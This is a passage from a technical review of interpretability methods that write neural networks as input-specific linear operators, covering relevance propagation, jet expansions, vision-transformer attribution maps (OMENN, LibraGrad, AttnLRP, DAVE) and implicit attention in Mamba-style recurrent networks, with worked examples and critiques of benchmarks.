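Better evidence comes from researchers who froze the same factors for a different purpose, layer-wise relevance propagation. These explanation methods pass an output score backward through a network, dividing it among the inputs at every layer. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) analysed where in a transformer the gradient times the input stops adding up to the score, and derived repaired rules. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) writes the rule for attention as a weighted sum with detached attention scores, which is Golden's treatment. Golden's addition was to compute the whole matrix instead of one vector of scores.

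Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested in *RelP* whether the frozen network predicts the effects of interventions. Models had to supply the right name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. They then replaced one component's activation in the original run with its activation from a version with the names swapped, and measured how far the model's preference between the names moved. This procedure, activation patching, shows a component's real effect but needs a separate run for each component. They estimate this effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient through a network with frozen normalization, attention weights and activation gates. With the simplest of their rules for linear layers, that product is exactly the frozen operator's prediction.

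For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the frozen version's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. Across 100 prompt pairs and eight models of up to 7 billion parameters, the frozen version did consistently better, though its advantage was smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs.

This is consistent with the Swish example in the previous section, where the slope predicted a small change better than the gain did, because patching makes large changes. If the input of a Swish unit goes from 1 to 0, its output falls by 0.731, which is exactly what the gain predicts, while the slope predicts 0.928. Swapping an activation lies somewhere between a tiny step, where the slope is right, and complete removal, where the gain is. Normalization adds to the difference between the two predictions, because its gradient discards part of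 any change that reaches it.

Arora and colleagues applied the test to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated layers. They ranked neurons by their scores on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, then set all but the highest-ranked to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. The ranking worked better than one from integrated gradients, a method that averages ordinary gradients over several steps. They ran these tests on the original model with its nonlinear parts working, so the result does not depend on how well the frozen network approximates the original.

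The advantage is smaller on a benchmark for locating the larger components behind a behaviour. The method of Arora and colleagues has the same average score as a plain-gradient method, 0.08 (lower is better), although they call theirs the best. The plain gradients did slightly better on two of the five tasks.

These experiments are good evidence for freezing attention weights and normalization when predicting the effect of swapping or removing internal components. They provide little evidence about Golden's choice of which branch to freeze in gated MLPs. The strongest result is on GPT-2, which has no gated MLPs, and both groups used the half split for models that do. Arora and colleagues justify the half split on the grounds that the contributions then add up to the output, but this is also true when either branch is frozen. The experiments also test only one weighted row of the operator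 at a time, so they don't test the singular vectors of the full matrix.

### Jet expansions, a rival decomposition

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into paths instead of freezing it. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so information can pass through a layer's computation or bypass it. A model with two layers has four paths: through neither layer, only the first, only the second, or both. A model with $L$ layers has $2^L$ paths. If the layers were linear, the output would be exactly the sum of the paths.

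In a real model, a layer's output for a sum differs from the sum of its outputs for the parts. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the layer's function with jets, which are Taylor polynomials around chosen base points. A first-order jet is a tangent line, including both its slope and its constant term. They expand around each part of the sum separately and combine the expansions with weights that add up to 1. They put the approximation error in an explicit remainder, so the paths and the remainder always add up to the output.

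For a ReLU, the remainder can be zero. If an input of 2 is split into 3 and −1, the tangent line at 3 has slope 1 and gives the correct output, 3 − 1 = 2, while the tangent line at −1 gives 0. Putting all the weight on the first expansion therefore makes the result exact. If the parts are 1 and −3, the correct output is 0, and all the weight goes on the second expansion. Chen and colleagues prove that a residual network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs has an exact first-order expansion. The expansion weights depend on the input, as the ReLU masks did.

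Expanding a smooth model generally leaves a remainder, which higher-order polynomials do not necessarily eliminate. The cosine similarity between the expanded logits and the real ones, averaged over 100 sentences, was close to 1 for GPT-2 models and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. In one GPT-Neo example it was 0.993, and every top prediction matched. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because in many runs the researchers had optimized the expansion's weights to make the remainder small for that particular input. They state that the expansions are not unique and depend on the chosen order and weights.

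Both decompositions therefore leave much to the analyst's judgment, but they handle the nonlinearity differently. Golden's operator absorbs all of it into the frozen factors, so the reconstruction is exact but doesn't show how much those factors matter. A jet expansion uses the slope of the nonlinearity and gives what it fails to cover as an explicit remainder. Its paths are also functions that can be applied to other inputs, while a frozen matrix is specific to one prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore run short paths on the entire vocabulary to produce a table of the word pairs a model scores highly, without using any test sentences. By this measure, the chat version of Llama 2 retained almost all of the base model's toxic word associations, although it scored 0 on a standard toxicity test, down from 21.25 for the base model. Prompts designed to provoke toxic text still succeeded 84% of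 the time on the chat version, compared with 88% on the base model.

They also tested some paths by intervention. Based on its table, one MLP in Llama 2 appeared to add the ending "-ing", and removing that MLP lowered the corresponding logit by 14.61. Removing an MLP with the same apparent role in OLMo-7B lowered the logit by only 0.58. The tables can evidently help identify components that matter, but the strength of a component's apparent role is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

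Jets also include the logit lens as a special case, the zeroth-order expansion of the final decoding step. The logit lens and the path decompositions therefore belong to one family, ordered by how much of the later computation each keeps.

### An operator for one sequence

Golden states that the detached Jacobian holds only at the input that produced it, and therefore calls the model "pointwise linear". A small change to an embedding changes the normalization factors, the gates and the attention weights. In the two-token example, raising the first token's attention score by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its weight by $0.25 \times 0.75\,\varepsilon$, about $0.19\,\varepsilon$, and lowers the other weight by the same amount. The output moves by about $(0.075, -0.15)\,\varepsilon$, which is part of the operator variation.

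Golden argues that this matters little for language models. Their input is always a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they never receive points between embeddings, and there is no obvious need to know how they would behave at those points.

This limitation is more serious for text, because the smallest possible change replaces one token with another, which is a jump between distant points in the input space. People also usually ask about changes of this kind, such as whether the answer would differ if the prompt named another city. A ReLU network's operator holds over a region around the input, which may contain other real inputs. The detached Jacobian is guaranteed only for the sequence at which it was computed, and the guarantee doesn't extend even to sequences that differ by one token.

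Suppose the first token in the example changes from (1, 7) to (7, 1), and its attention weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The old matrices predict (1.8, 2.1), while the live computation gives (1.6, 2.2). The prediction gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size. Both embeddings have the same root mean square, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the attention weights.

Not all inputs of interest come from the vocabulary. Activation patching, ablation and steering change a model's activations directly, and these can take any value. Golden's own steering method applies a matrix computed from one prompt to the embeddings of another, which is useful only if the matrix remains somewhat accurate for inputs other than the one it was computed from.

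In the patching results, factors recorded on one sentence predicted the effects of activations from another with a correlation of 0.956, which suggests that frozen factors sometimes carry over to other inputs. But the two sentences differed only in the order of two names, so most attention weights and gates probably changed little between them. Accuracy is unlikely to be as high for an unrelated sentence. A simple test of how quickly it falls is to replace one word, apply the original sentence's matrices to the new embeddings, and compare the predicted logits with the real ones, first for near-synonyms and then for words that change the meaning.

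## Vision transformers: biases, unstable gradients and tests on images

A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of tokens. ViT-B/16, the usual test model, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, and a linear layer turns each patch into a token. The model adds a learned embedding of the patch's position to each token. Many versions also have a class token, which starts from a learned constant instead of a patch and supplies the final scores. The tokens pass through attention, normalization and MLP layers, as in a language model.

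Unlike the language models in the previous section, vision transformers have biases in nearly every layer. Their frozen operator therefore needs a bias term, and making a map of the image requires deciding where to put the biases. Pixels can also change by small amounts, unlike tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so we can test how the operator behaves on slightly altered images.

### A channel of ones

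Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues (2024), in *OMENN*, write each layer as an affine map, with the attention weights, normalization scales and activation gates frozen as in the language models. Multiplying the layers together gives

$$f(x) = \Omega_w\,x + \sum_i \Omega_{b_i} b_i,$$

where $\Omega_w$ is the product of all the layer matrices and $\Omega_{b_i}$ is the product of those that come after the bias $b_i$. This is exact, but the biases of deep layers have no pixels attached to them.

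To attach them, Wróbel and colleagues add an extra channel to the image, with the value 1 at every position, and move each layer's bias into its weight matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X & \mathbf{1} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} XW + \mathbf{1}b & \mathbf{1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last column carries the ones forward to the next layer. The final operator has an extra entry for each pixel, $\beta_p$, which is that pixel's share of all the biases. Pixel $p$ contributes its colour values times their weights, plus $\beta_p$, and the contributions of all pixels add up to the class score.

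In a small example, an image has two patches with one number each, 2 and 4. A value layer triples each number and adds 1, giving 7 and 13. The second position attends to the first patch with weight 0.25 and to itself with weight 0.75, so its output is 11.5. The two numbers contribute 1.5 and 9. The attention weights split the bias between the patches, adding 0.25 to the first contribution and 0.75 to the second, so the map is (1.75, 9.75).

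If a later layer subtracts 2 at the second position, the score becomes 9.5. OMENN's attention layer leaves the ones unchanged at each position, so the whole −2 goes to the second patch and the map becomes (1.75, 7.75). But the ones could equally well pass through the attention weights, which sum to 1. The −2 would then split into −0.5 and −1.5, giving a map of (1.25, 8.25). Both maps add up to 9.5, so the sum does not determine how to divide a bias between patches.

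Other layers need similar conventions. OMENN spreads the bias of a convolution evenly over the pixels under the filter. A class token covers no pixels, so the network does not determine where its biases should go. Position embeddings are also constants, and *Revisiting LRP* criticizes existing relevance methods for transformers for leaving them out. Without them, the methods' relevance totals no longer match the output.

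The size of the bias term depends partly on how a method treats the mean in layer normalization. Normalizing the token (1, 3) subtracts its mean, 2, and divides by its standard deviation, 1, to give (−1, 1). OMENN's formula puts the mean into the bias, so the layer has a scale of 1 and a bias of −2. If the mean is instead treated as a linear function of the token, as it could be in LinearScope, the layer has no bias.

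### Results on synthetic birds and photographs

Wróbel and colleagues motivate the method with a GELU unit at an input of −0.75, where the output is −0.17 and the slope is approximately zero. Multiplying the input by the frozen gain, about 0.22, reproduces the output. The near-zero gradient correctly gives the unit's response to a tiny change in input, although they describe it as incorrect.

Their main benchmark, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated birds in 50 classes, assembled from five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail). It scores each map on identifying the parts that matter, ranking them by their real effect and distinguishing between classes. A second test, from the Quantus toolkit, sets random groups of pixels to zero in ImageNet photographs and correlates the network's response with the map's values for those pixels.

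| Method | FunnyBirds, ViT-B/16 | FunnyBirds, VGG-16 | FunnyBirds, ResNet-50 | Quantus, ViT-B/16 | Quantus, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMENN | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Chefer LRP | 0.86 | – | – | 0.022 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| GradCAM | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.017 | 0.065 |
| Input × gradient | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Gradient alone | – | – | – | 0.032 | 0.021 |

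Chefer LRP is an earlier relevance method for transformers, and GradCAM is a coarse map built from the features of one layer.

OMENN narrowly comes first on the transformer but scores below integrated gradients on ResNet-50. The paper's own table contradicts a caption stating that OMENN beats every method on both convolutional networks. On the transformer, OMENN is best at telling classes apart, with a score of 0.97. It scores 0.74 at ranking parts by their real effect, which is the closest of these measures to faithfulness. Chefer LRP also scores 0.74, and RISE, which hides random regions and records the model's score, gets 0.79.

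Because VGG-16 uses ReLUs, OMENN's operator for it is the gradient, and OMENN's map is input × gradient plus the biases. Yet OMENN scores about 0.2 higher than input × gradient. The improvement must come from the biases or from the way Wróbel and colleagues process their maps. They discard every negative contribution, remove outliers and smooth the rest. The maps they test therefore no longer add up to the class score, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the value of exactness.

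The Quantus correlations are all tiny. Wróbel and colleagues present 0.053 as nearly double the next best score, but it is about 1.7 times the gradient's 0.032. A correlation of 0.053 accounts for about 0.3% of the variance, so although the operator reproduces the score perfectly on the full image, at least before the processing, it is almost useless for predicting what happens when random pixels are removed.

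### How much biases and exactness matter

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) freezes the same factors and uses an even split for gated MLPs. Across seven vision models, the sum of its pixel and bias contributions differed from the score by an average of 0.0, compared with 11.0 for ordinary gradients.

They also undid parts of the method one at a time on EVA2-S, a small vision transformer with gated MLPs, and measured how quickly the model's predictions failed as they removed the pixels that each map ranked highest. The full method scored 71.7 (higher is better). Letting gradients flow through the normalization statistics reduced the score to 49.9, and letting them flow through the attention weights reduced it to 65.2. Leaving out the biases had almost no effect, with a score of 71.5.

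This last figure probably understates the role of biases in a pixel map. The variant tested, FullGrad+, adds up contributions from the inputs of every layer, and the inputs of later layers already contain the effects of earlier biases. For the same reason, its total no longer equals the class score. It still does far better in deletion tests, with an average score of 64.2 over the seven models, against 45.1 for the frozen operator's pixel contributions alone, so a map's exactness is largely separate from how well it does in these tests.

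### AttnLRP keeps the softmax live

Freezing the attention weights gives no credit to the queries and keys that produced them. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object to this in *AttnLRP* and propose different rules. Their method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output score, called relevance, back through the layers.

- At a linear layer, an input receives relevance in proportion to its value times its weight, $R_i = \sum_j W_{ji}x_i R_j / (z_j + \varepsilon)$, where $z_j$ is the layer's output and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
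- At an activation function, or the division in a normalization layer, relevance passes through unchanged.
- At the product of attention weights and values, each factor receives half.
- At the softmax, attention score $z_i$ receives $z_i\,(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$, where $s_i$ is the resulting weight and $R_i$ the relevance that arrives at it.

The rules for linear layers, activations and normalization give the same result as the frozen operator. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule is the gradient of the softmax times its input. This rule therefore reintroduces the operator variation.

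For example, suppose the attention scores are 1.099 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. With frozen weights, the values receive 3 and 2. Under AttnLRP, the values receive 1.5 and 1, and the weights also receive 1.5 and 1. The softmax rule then gives the first score 1.099 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41 and the second score 0. The values and scores together receive 2.09 instead of 5.

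Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing part of the score to a hidden bias in the softmax, because a softmax returns nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. This is defensible, but it leaves a large part of the score unattributed to any part of the image. Mehri and colleagues measured an average difference of 13.6 between AttnLRP's contributions and the score.

On ViT-B/16, Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant parts of the image first and the other from removing the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored 6.19, while CP-LRP, an older method that freezes the attention weights, scored 2.53. However, AttnLRP also used a modified rule for linear layers, which favours positive contributions to reduce noise, and CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same modification. Nearly all of the improvement on this model therefore came from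 the linear rule, and very little from sending relevance through the softmax. The language results favour the new attention rules more clearly. When Llama 2 7B predicted the next word of Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP scored 7.85.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the half-and-half rule's results also depend on the order in which the code multiplies factors. In 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 if the code first multiplies 2 by 3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies 3 by 4. In both cases, setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24. On the language model BERT, CP-LRP matched the real effect of leaving out one token at a time better than AttnLRP did, and freezing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. CP-LRP thus does better when a single input is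 removed, although AttnLRP does better when many are removed in order of rank.

### Operator variation in DAVE

Wróbel returned to the frozen operator in *DAVE*, with the aim of producing pixel maps that stay steady when the image changes slightly. DAVE describes a layer as $F(X) = L(X)(X) + B$, where $X$ has one row per token. The operator $L(X)$ takes one of two forms:

$$L(X)(X) = W_t(X)\,X\,W_d \qquad \text{or} \qquad L(X)(X) = \Phi(X) \odot X.$$

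The first form covers attention, where $W_t(X)$ contains the attention weights and $W_d$ the fixed value and output weights. It also covers normalization, where the mean is not held constant. The second form covers activation functions, with $\Phi(X)$ as the gates. DAVE keeps the $L(X)$ term of the layer's derivative, called the effective transformation. It discards the operator variation because that term can amplify small, rapid fluctuations in the gates until they dominate the gradient.

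For example, the single unit $f(x) = x\,(1 + 0.01 \sin 100\pi x)$ has a gate that always lies between 0.99 and 1.01. At $x = 1$, the gate is 1 and the operator variation is $0.01 \times 100\pi = 3.14$, so the gradient is 4.14. At $x = 1.01$, the gate is again 1, but the operator variation is −3.17, so the gradient is −2.17. Between these points the output moves from 1 to 1.01, which matches the prediction from the gate at $x = 1$, whereas linear extrapolation with the gradient at $x = 1$ gives 1.041.

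The argument for removing the operator variation depends on that variation being a ripple. Where a gate changes steadily, the variation carries real information. For example, $f(x) = x \cdot x$ has a gradient of 6 at $x = 3$, but a gain of only 3 if the first factor is frozen. Extrapolating to $x = 3.1$ with the gradient gives 9.6, close to the true output of 9.61, while the frozen gain gives 9.3. A vision transformer presumably has both kinds of variation, and DAVE removes both. The evidence that ripple dominates in real models is a set of pictures in which maps look cleaner without the operator variation, although Mehri and colleagues' ablation on EVA2-S also gives quantitative support for removing it.

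### Averaging over nearby images

The frozen operator's maps still contain a grid that follows the edges of the patches. To remove it, DAVE relies on the idea that a map should turn with the image when the image turns, which a pattern tied to the patch grid does not do. The method alters the image, computes the operator, reverses the alteration on the operator and averages the results:

$$\tilde W(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \varepsilon))\big)\big], \qquad \text{map} = \tilde W(X) \odot X.$$

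Here $\tau$ is a random rotation of up to 20 degrees in either direction, a shift of up to a tenth of the image and, half the time, a mirror reflection. The researchers chose this range of rotations after finding that it changed the predicted probabilities relatively little. The noise $\varepsilon$ smooths out rapid changes in the operator. DAVE averages 50 samples because the benchmark results stopped improving beyond that number. Each sample takes a forward and a backward pass.

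For ordinary transformers, the noise is stronger than the formula implies. The actual input is $(1-t)X + \sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}\,\varepsilon$, with $t$ drawn between 0 and 0.5. At $t = 0.5$, the image keeps half its amplitude and the noise has an amplitude of 0.87. These models receive images scaled to a variance of about 1, so the noise variance in the noisiest samples is roughly three times the image variance.

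Averaging also breaks the defining property of an effective operator, which is that applying it to the input reproduces the output. At an input of 1, the Swish unit has a gain of 0.731, so its output is also 0.731. If noise moves the input to 3 half of the time and to −1 the other half, the gains are 0.953 and 0.269. Their average is 0.611, and multiplying this by the original input gives 0.611 instead of 0.731. DAVE's final map also leaves out the biases, so it would miss the class score even without averaging. The paper doesn't report the reconstruction error, which would take one extra line of code to measure and would show how far the averaged operator is from the computation on a given image. Although an average over neighbours no longer describes one forward pass, it may well be a better description of what the network generally does with such images.

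### DAVE's benchmarks

DAVE's main tests measure whether the map highlights the right object. The grid pointing game places four images of different classes in a square and measures the share of positive attribution for one class that lands in the correct quarter. A uniform map would score 25%. The energy pointing game measures the share that lands inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The models are ViT-B/16, two versions of DeiT (the same architecture trained with different recipes), and DINO, which learned its features without labels. Each table cell gives the grid score, then the energy score, in percent.

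| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 60.2 / 78.6 | 63.5 / 82.2 | 65.8 / 82.4 | 51.3 / 83.4 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 / 60.8 | 54.6 / 68.2 | 53.8 / 77.7 | 37.5 / 76.0 |
| Chefer LRP | 55.0 / 80.8 | 55.5 / 79.6 | 52.3 / 81.9 | 50.0 / 81.6 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 / 80.1 | 42.6 / 77.8 | 34.6 / 77.5 | 29.0 / 82.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 / 56.0 | 30.2 / 60.8 | 31.5 / 68.1 | 33.1 / 70.9 |
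| Input × gradient | 32.7 / 55.3 | 30.3 / 62.7 | 30.0 / 67.3 | 33.3 / 70.0 |

LeGrad sums gradients with respect to the attention maps of each layer. SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradients over noisy copies of the image.

DAVE does best in every comparison except the energy score on ViT-B. SmoothGrad is barely better than input × gradient, so adding noise and averaging does little to improve a gradient that still contains the operator variation. It is harder to tell how much averaging helps once the variation is removed, because for ordinary transformers the paper shows the stages of the method only in pictures.

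One indirect measurement comes from B-cos networks, which have no biases and are built so that their own input-dependent matrix serves as the explanation. For these models, comparing DAVE with the built-in explanation mostly tests the effect of averaging. On the plain B-cos transformer, averaging raised the grid score from 79.7 to 84.0 and the energy score from 69.4 to 78.6. On a version that begins with convolutions, the grid score rose only from 87.7 to 88.4. Convolutions at the input already reduce the patch pattern, which may explain the smaller gain.

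The evidence that DAVE is stable is weaker. After a rotation of 5 degrees and shifts of 20 and 8 pixels, DAVE highlights the same features as before, while AttnLRP and LeGrad do not. But DAVE averages over rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 22 pixels, so its consistency under these changes largely follows from its design. A fairer test would use changes that DAVE does not average over, such as a change of lighting.

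The pointing games also don't test faithfulness. If a classifier recognizes a boat by the water around it, a faithful map would get a low energy score, while a program that only outlines objects would get a high one.

### What deleting pixels can show

Deletion tests at least involve the model's behaviour. DAVE sets pixels to zero, from least to most important, and records the probability of the original class. Its curves are the flattest on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III, which means that removing the pixels with low attribution had little effect on that probability. The paper gives the curves without summary numbers.

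The order in which patches are removed can change which method scores better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches of an image in both orders and subtracts one area from the other. On ImageNet, its own method, BiCAM, did better than AGCAM when the least important patches were removed first, with 0.548 against 0.530. AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first, with 0.161 against 0.165 (lower is better). DAVE reports only the results of removing the least important patches first, which mainly measures how well a map identifies the background.

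A more basic limitation of deletion curves for judging an operator is that they use only the ranking of the patches' contributions. The frozen operator predicts that setting a patch to zero will lower the score by that patch's contribution. Multiplying every contribution by ten would leave the curve unchanged but make these predictions wrong by a factor of ten.

The test images are also a problem. A photograph with half of its patches blanked out resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because evidence was removed or simply because the image is unfamiliar. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, along with the sensitivity to the value that fills the gaps. In their work, one baseline method produced less faithful maps when it filled gaps with 0 than when it used 0.5. They use the area between the two removal curves as a more robust measure. Subtracting one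 curve from the other cancels the damage that both removal orders share, but not all of the damage, because the two orders produce different half-deleted images, which may be unfamiliar in different ways.

FunnyBirds avoids much of this difficulty because its training images include birds with missing parts. For ordinary photographs, the equivalent of activation patching would be to replace a patch with one from a similar photograph and compare the actual change in the score with the change the operator predicts. The predicted change is the difference between the two patches multiplied by the frozen weights. OMENN, LibraGrad and DAVE do not include this comparison, so their results show that frozen operators map well where the evidence lies, but not that they predict how the network would respond if the evidence changed.

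## Mamba and other gated linear recurrent networks

A transformer keeps information about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed number of values, called its state, at every step. LSTMs and other older designs pass the state through a nonlinear function during each update. Mamba, RWKV, Griffin and Gated DeltaNet use updates that are linear in the state, with coefficients that depend on the input. Recording those coefficients during one run is enough to write the layer as a matrix.

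### Unrolling the recurrence

For a sequence with one number per token, the layer computes

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t,$$

starting from $h_0 = 0$. The coefficient $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $b_t$ how strongly the layer writes the new input, and $c_t$ how strongly it reads the state. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = c_t\,(a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1})\,b_s,$$

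where the product in brackets equals 1 when $s = t$. The weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ form the implicit attention matrix, which gives the weight of each earlier input position in each output position.

Let $a_2 = 0.5$ and $a_3 = 0.9$, and let every $b$ and $c$ equal 1. The matrix is

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third output therefore weights the inputs by 0.45, 0.9 and 1. For inputs of 2, 1 and 3, it is 0.9 + 0.9 + 3 = 4.8. The recurrence gives the same result, with states of 2, 2 and 4.8. Rerunning the layer on (1, 0, 0) with the same coefficients returns the first column of the matrix, and none of these calculations requires computing a gradient.

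Unlike softmax attention weights, these weights can be negative, and a row need not sum to 1. They are also more constrained. A transformer can give the second token no weight and still attend to the first, but here the first token's contribution is multiplied by both $a_2$ and $a_3$. If $a_3$ is close to zero, almost nothing from the first two tokens reaches any later position.

### Hidden attention in Mamba's core layer

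Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, applied this unrolling to the core of Mamba, its selective state-space layer. The core treats each channel, meaning one entry of every token's list, as a separate sequence with a state of $N$ numbers. For each state number, the coefficients are

$$a_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad b_t = \Delta_t B_t, \qquad c_t = C_t,$$

where $A$ is a learned negative number. The layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the whole token. In older state-space layers such as S4, the coefficients do not depend on the input, so the same matrix applies to every sequence.

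The step size controls both forgetting and writing. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.693 halves the old state and writes the input with weight $0.693\,B_t$. A step size of 0.105 keeps 90% of the old state and writes the input with weight $0.105\,B_t$. A token with a step size near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the state.

Ali and colleagues calculate that Mamba has about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer. The tiny version of Vision Mamba, an image classifier, has 384 channels per layer, each with $N$ inner matrices, compared with 3 attention heads in a similar transformer. The layer adds each channel's inner matrices together before using them, so this count overstates the variety. Ali and colleagues also note that the channels' matrices follow a common pattern, because all channels share the same $B_t$ and $C_t$.

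They turned these matrices into image maps in three ways. Raw attention averages them over channels and layers. Rollout averages them over channels, adds an identity matrix for each layer's skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Mamba-Attribution also multiplies the averaged matrix by the gradient of the class score at the block's output.

On average across the test images, patches close to the class token influenced it most. This is probably because, in the formula, each extra step between two positions multiplies the weight by another factor below 1.

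### Adding the convolution, activation and gate

The core is only part of a Mamba block. Before it, a short convolution mixes each value with the few before it, and a SiLU activation (another name for Swish) follows. After it, a gate multiplies the output. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included all of these by holding the gate and the sigmoid inside the SiLU at their recorded values. One channel of the block then becomes

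$$y = G\,\alpha\,S\,M\,x,$$

where $M$ is the convolution written as a matrix, $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the sigmoid values, and $G$ is a diagonal matrix of the gate values.

Suppose the convolution in this example adds half of the previous input to each input. The inputs 2, 1 and 3 become 2, 2 and 3.5, with sigmoids of 0.881, 0.881 and 0.971. If the core's coefficients stay the same and the gate at the third position is 0.5, the third row of the combined matrix is (0.3964, 0.6390, 0.4853). Its product with the inputs is 2.888, the same as the live output. The third input has the largest weight in the core's own matrix, but the second does in the combined matrix, because the convolution gives it an additional route into the state. The gate halves every weight in the row, so it doesn't change their proportions.

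Mamba-2, a later version, normalizes after the gate, which adds another diagonal matrix. The published formula for this matrix uses the standard deviation, but RMS normalization divides by the root mean square, without subtracting the mean. For the list (1, 7), the formula would divide by 3 instead of 5, so a replay should record the root mean square.

The same approach covers RWKV and Griffin. The core of RWKV is a running weighted average, with weights that depend on each token's content and shrink with distance. These weights are positive and sum to 1, as in a transformer. Griffin's core uses $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\; i_t x_t$, where $i_t$ is an input gate. For example, when $a_t = 0.6$, it keeps 0.6 of the old state and multiplies the gated input by 0.8. Both networks apply a gate after the core, and this gate again becomes a diagonal matrix. An appendix covers two more designs,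 RetNet and HGRN.

Zimerman and colleagues leave out biases and the linear layers that mix channels, and for RWKV they also ignore some mixing of adjacent tokens. Their matrix therefore reproduces a simplified channel. An effective operator for the whole block would have to include the omitted parts. As with the gated layers of language models, one could also freeze the core's output and let the gate vary, which would give a different matrix with the same output.

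### Tests on images and text

The same three researchers wrote both papers and tested their maps on a small Vision Mamba in each. The deletion scores in the table are areas under the curve of the model's accuracy as pixels are removed, and the last column shows how well the map overlaps the object's outline.

| Map | Matrix | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
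|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Core | 17.3 | 34.0 | 45.1 |
| Raw attention | Full block | 13.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | Core | 18.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Rollout | Full block | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| Attribution | Core | 16.6 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| Attribution | Full block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 62.5 |

The full-block matrix does better in every comparison. The corresponding attribution method on a small transformer scored 15.4, 48.1 and 60.6. The two models may react differently to missing pixels, so these figures don't show that Mamba is easier to explain. Ali and colleagues warn against that reading in the earlier paper.

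Zimerman and colleagues also removed components from the matrix and measured the overlap score again. The core alone scored 53.2. Adding the activation and the convolution raised this to 55.8, while adding the activation and the gate lowered it to 50.6. With all three, the score was 62.5. The gate therefore helps only when the matrix also includes the convolution. Leaving out only the activation barely changed the score, which was 62.4.

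The overlap test may overstate the benefit of including the convolution. Zimerman and colleagues observe that the convolution smooths the matrices, and a smoother map may cover an object better without being more faithful. The evidence for including the gate is stronger, because including it also improved the results when they added or removed words in film reviews.

Two tests on language models used science questions whose words were ranked by relevance. Adding the most relevant words first gave scores of 0.934 and 0.939 for the full-block matrix, compared with 0.915 and 0.918 for the core. Removing the least relevant words first gave errors of 1.588 and 1.082, compared with 1.765 and 1.239. The table's caption reverses which direction is better, but the paper's text treats both changes as improvements. The full-block matrix improves on the core by about 2% in the first test and at least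 10% in the second.

Zimerman and colleagues also used the attributions to choose material for prompts. On a sarcasm task, a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters was 44.5% accurate without this material, 53.1% accurate with material chosen using the core's attributions, and 56.2% accurate with material chosen using the full block's. Across six combinations of model and task, the full block's advantage over the core averaged only 1.2 percentage points.

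### Differential Mamba

The two matrices also guided the design of a new network. Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025), in *Differential Mamba*, wanted to reduce the weight that Mamba gives to irrelevant tokens. They borrowed a technique from transformers that subtracts one attention matrix from another:

$$A = A_1 - \lambda A_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is learned. Subtracting the outputs of two core layers did not work well, and the resulting network fell short of ordinary Mamba. Subtracting the outputs of two full blocks did work. On the WikiText-103 collection, a 12-layer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 20.41 to 20.01. With 6 layers it fell from 22.42 to 22.22.

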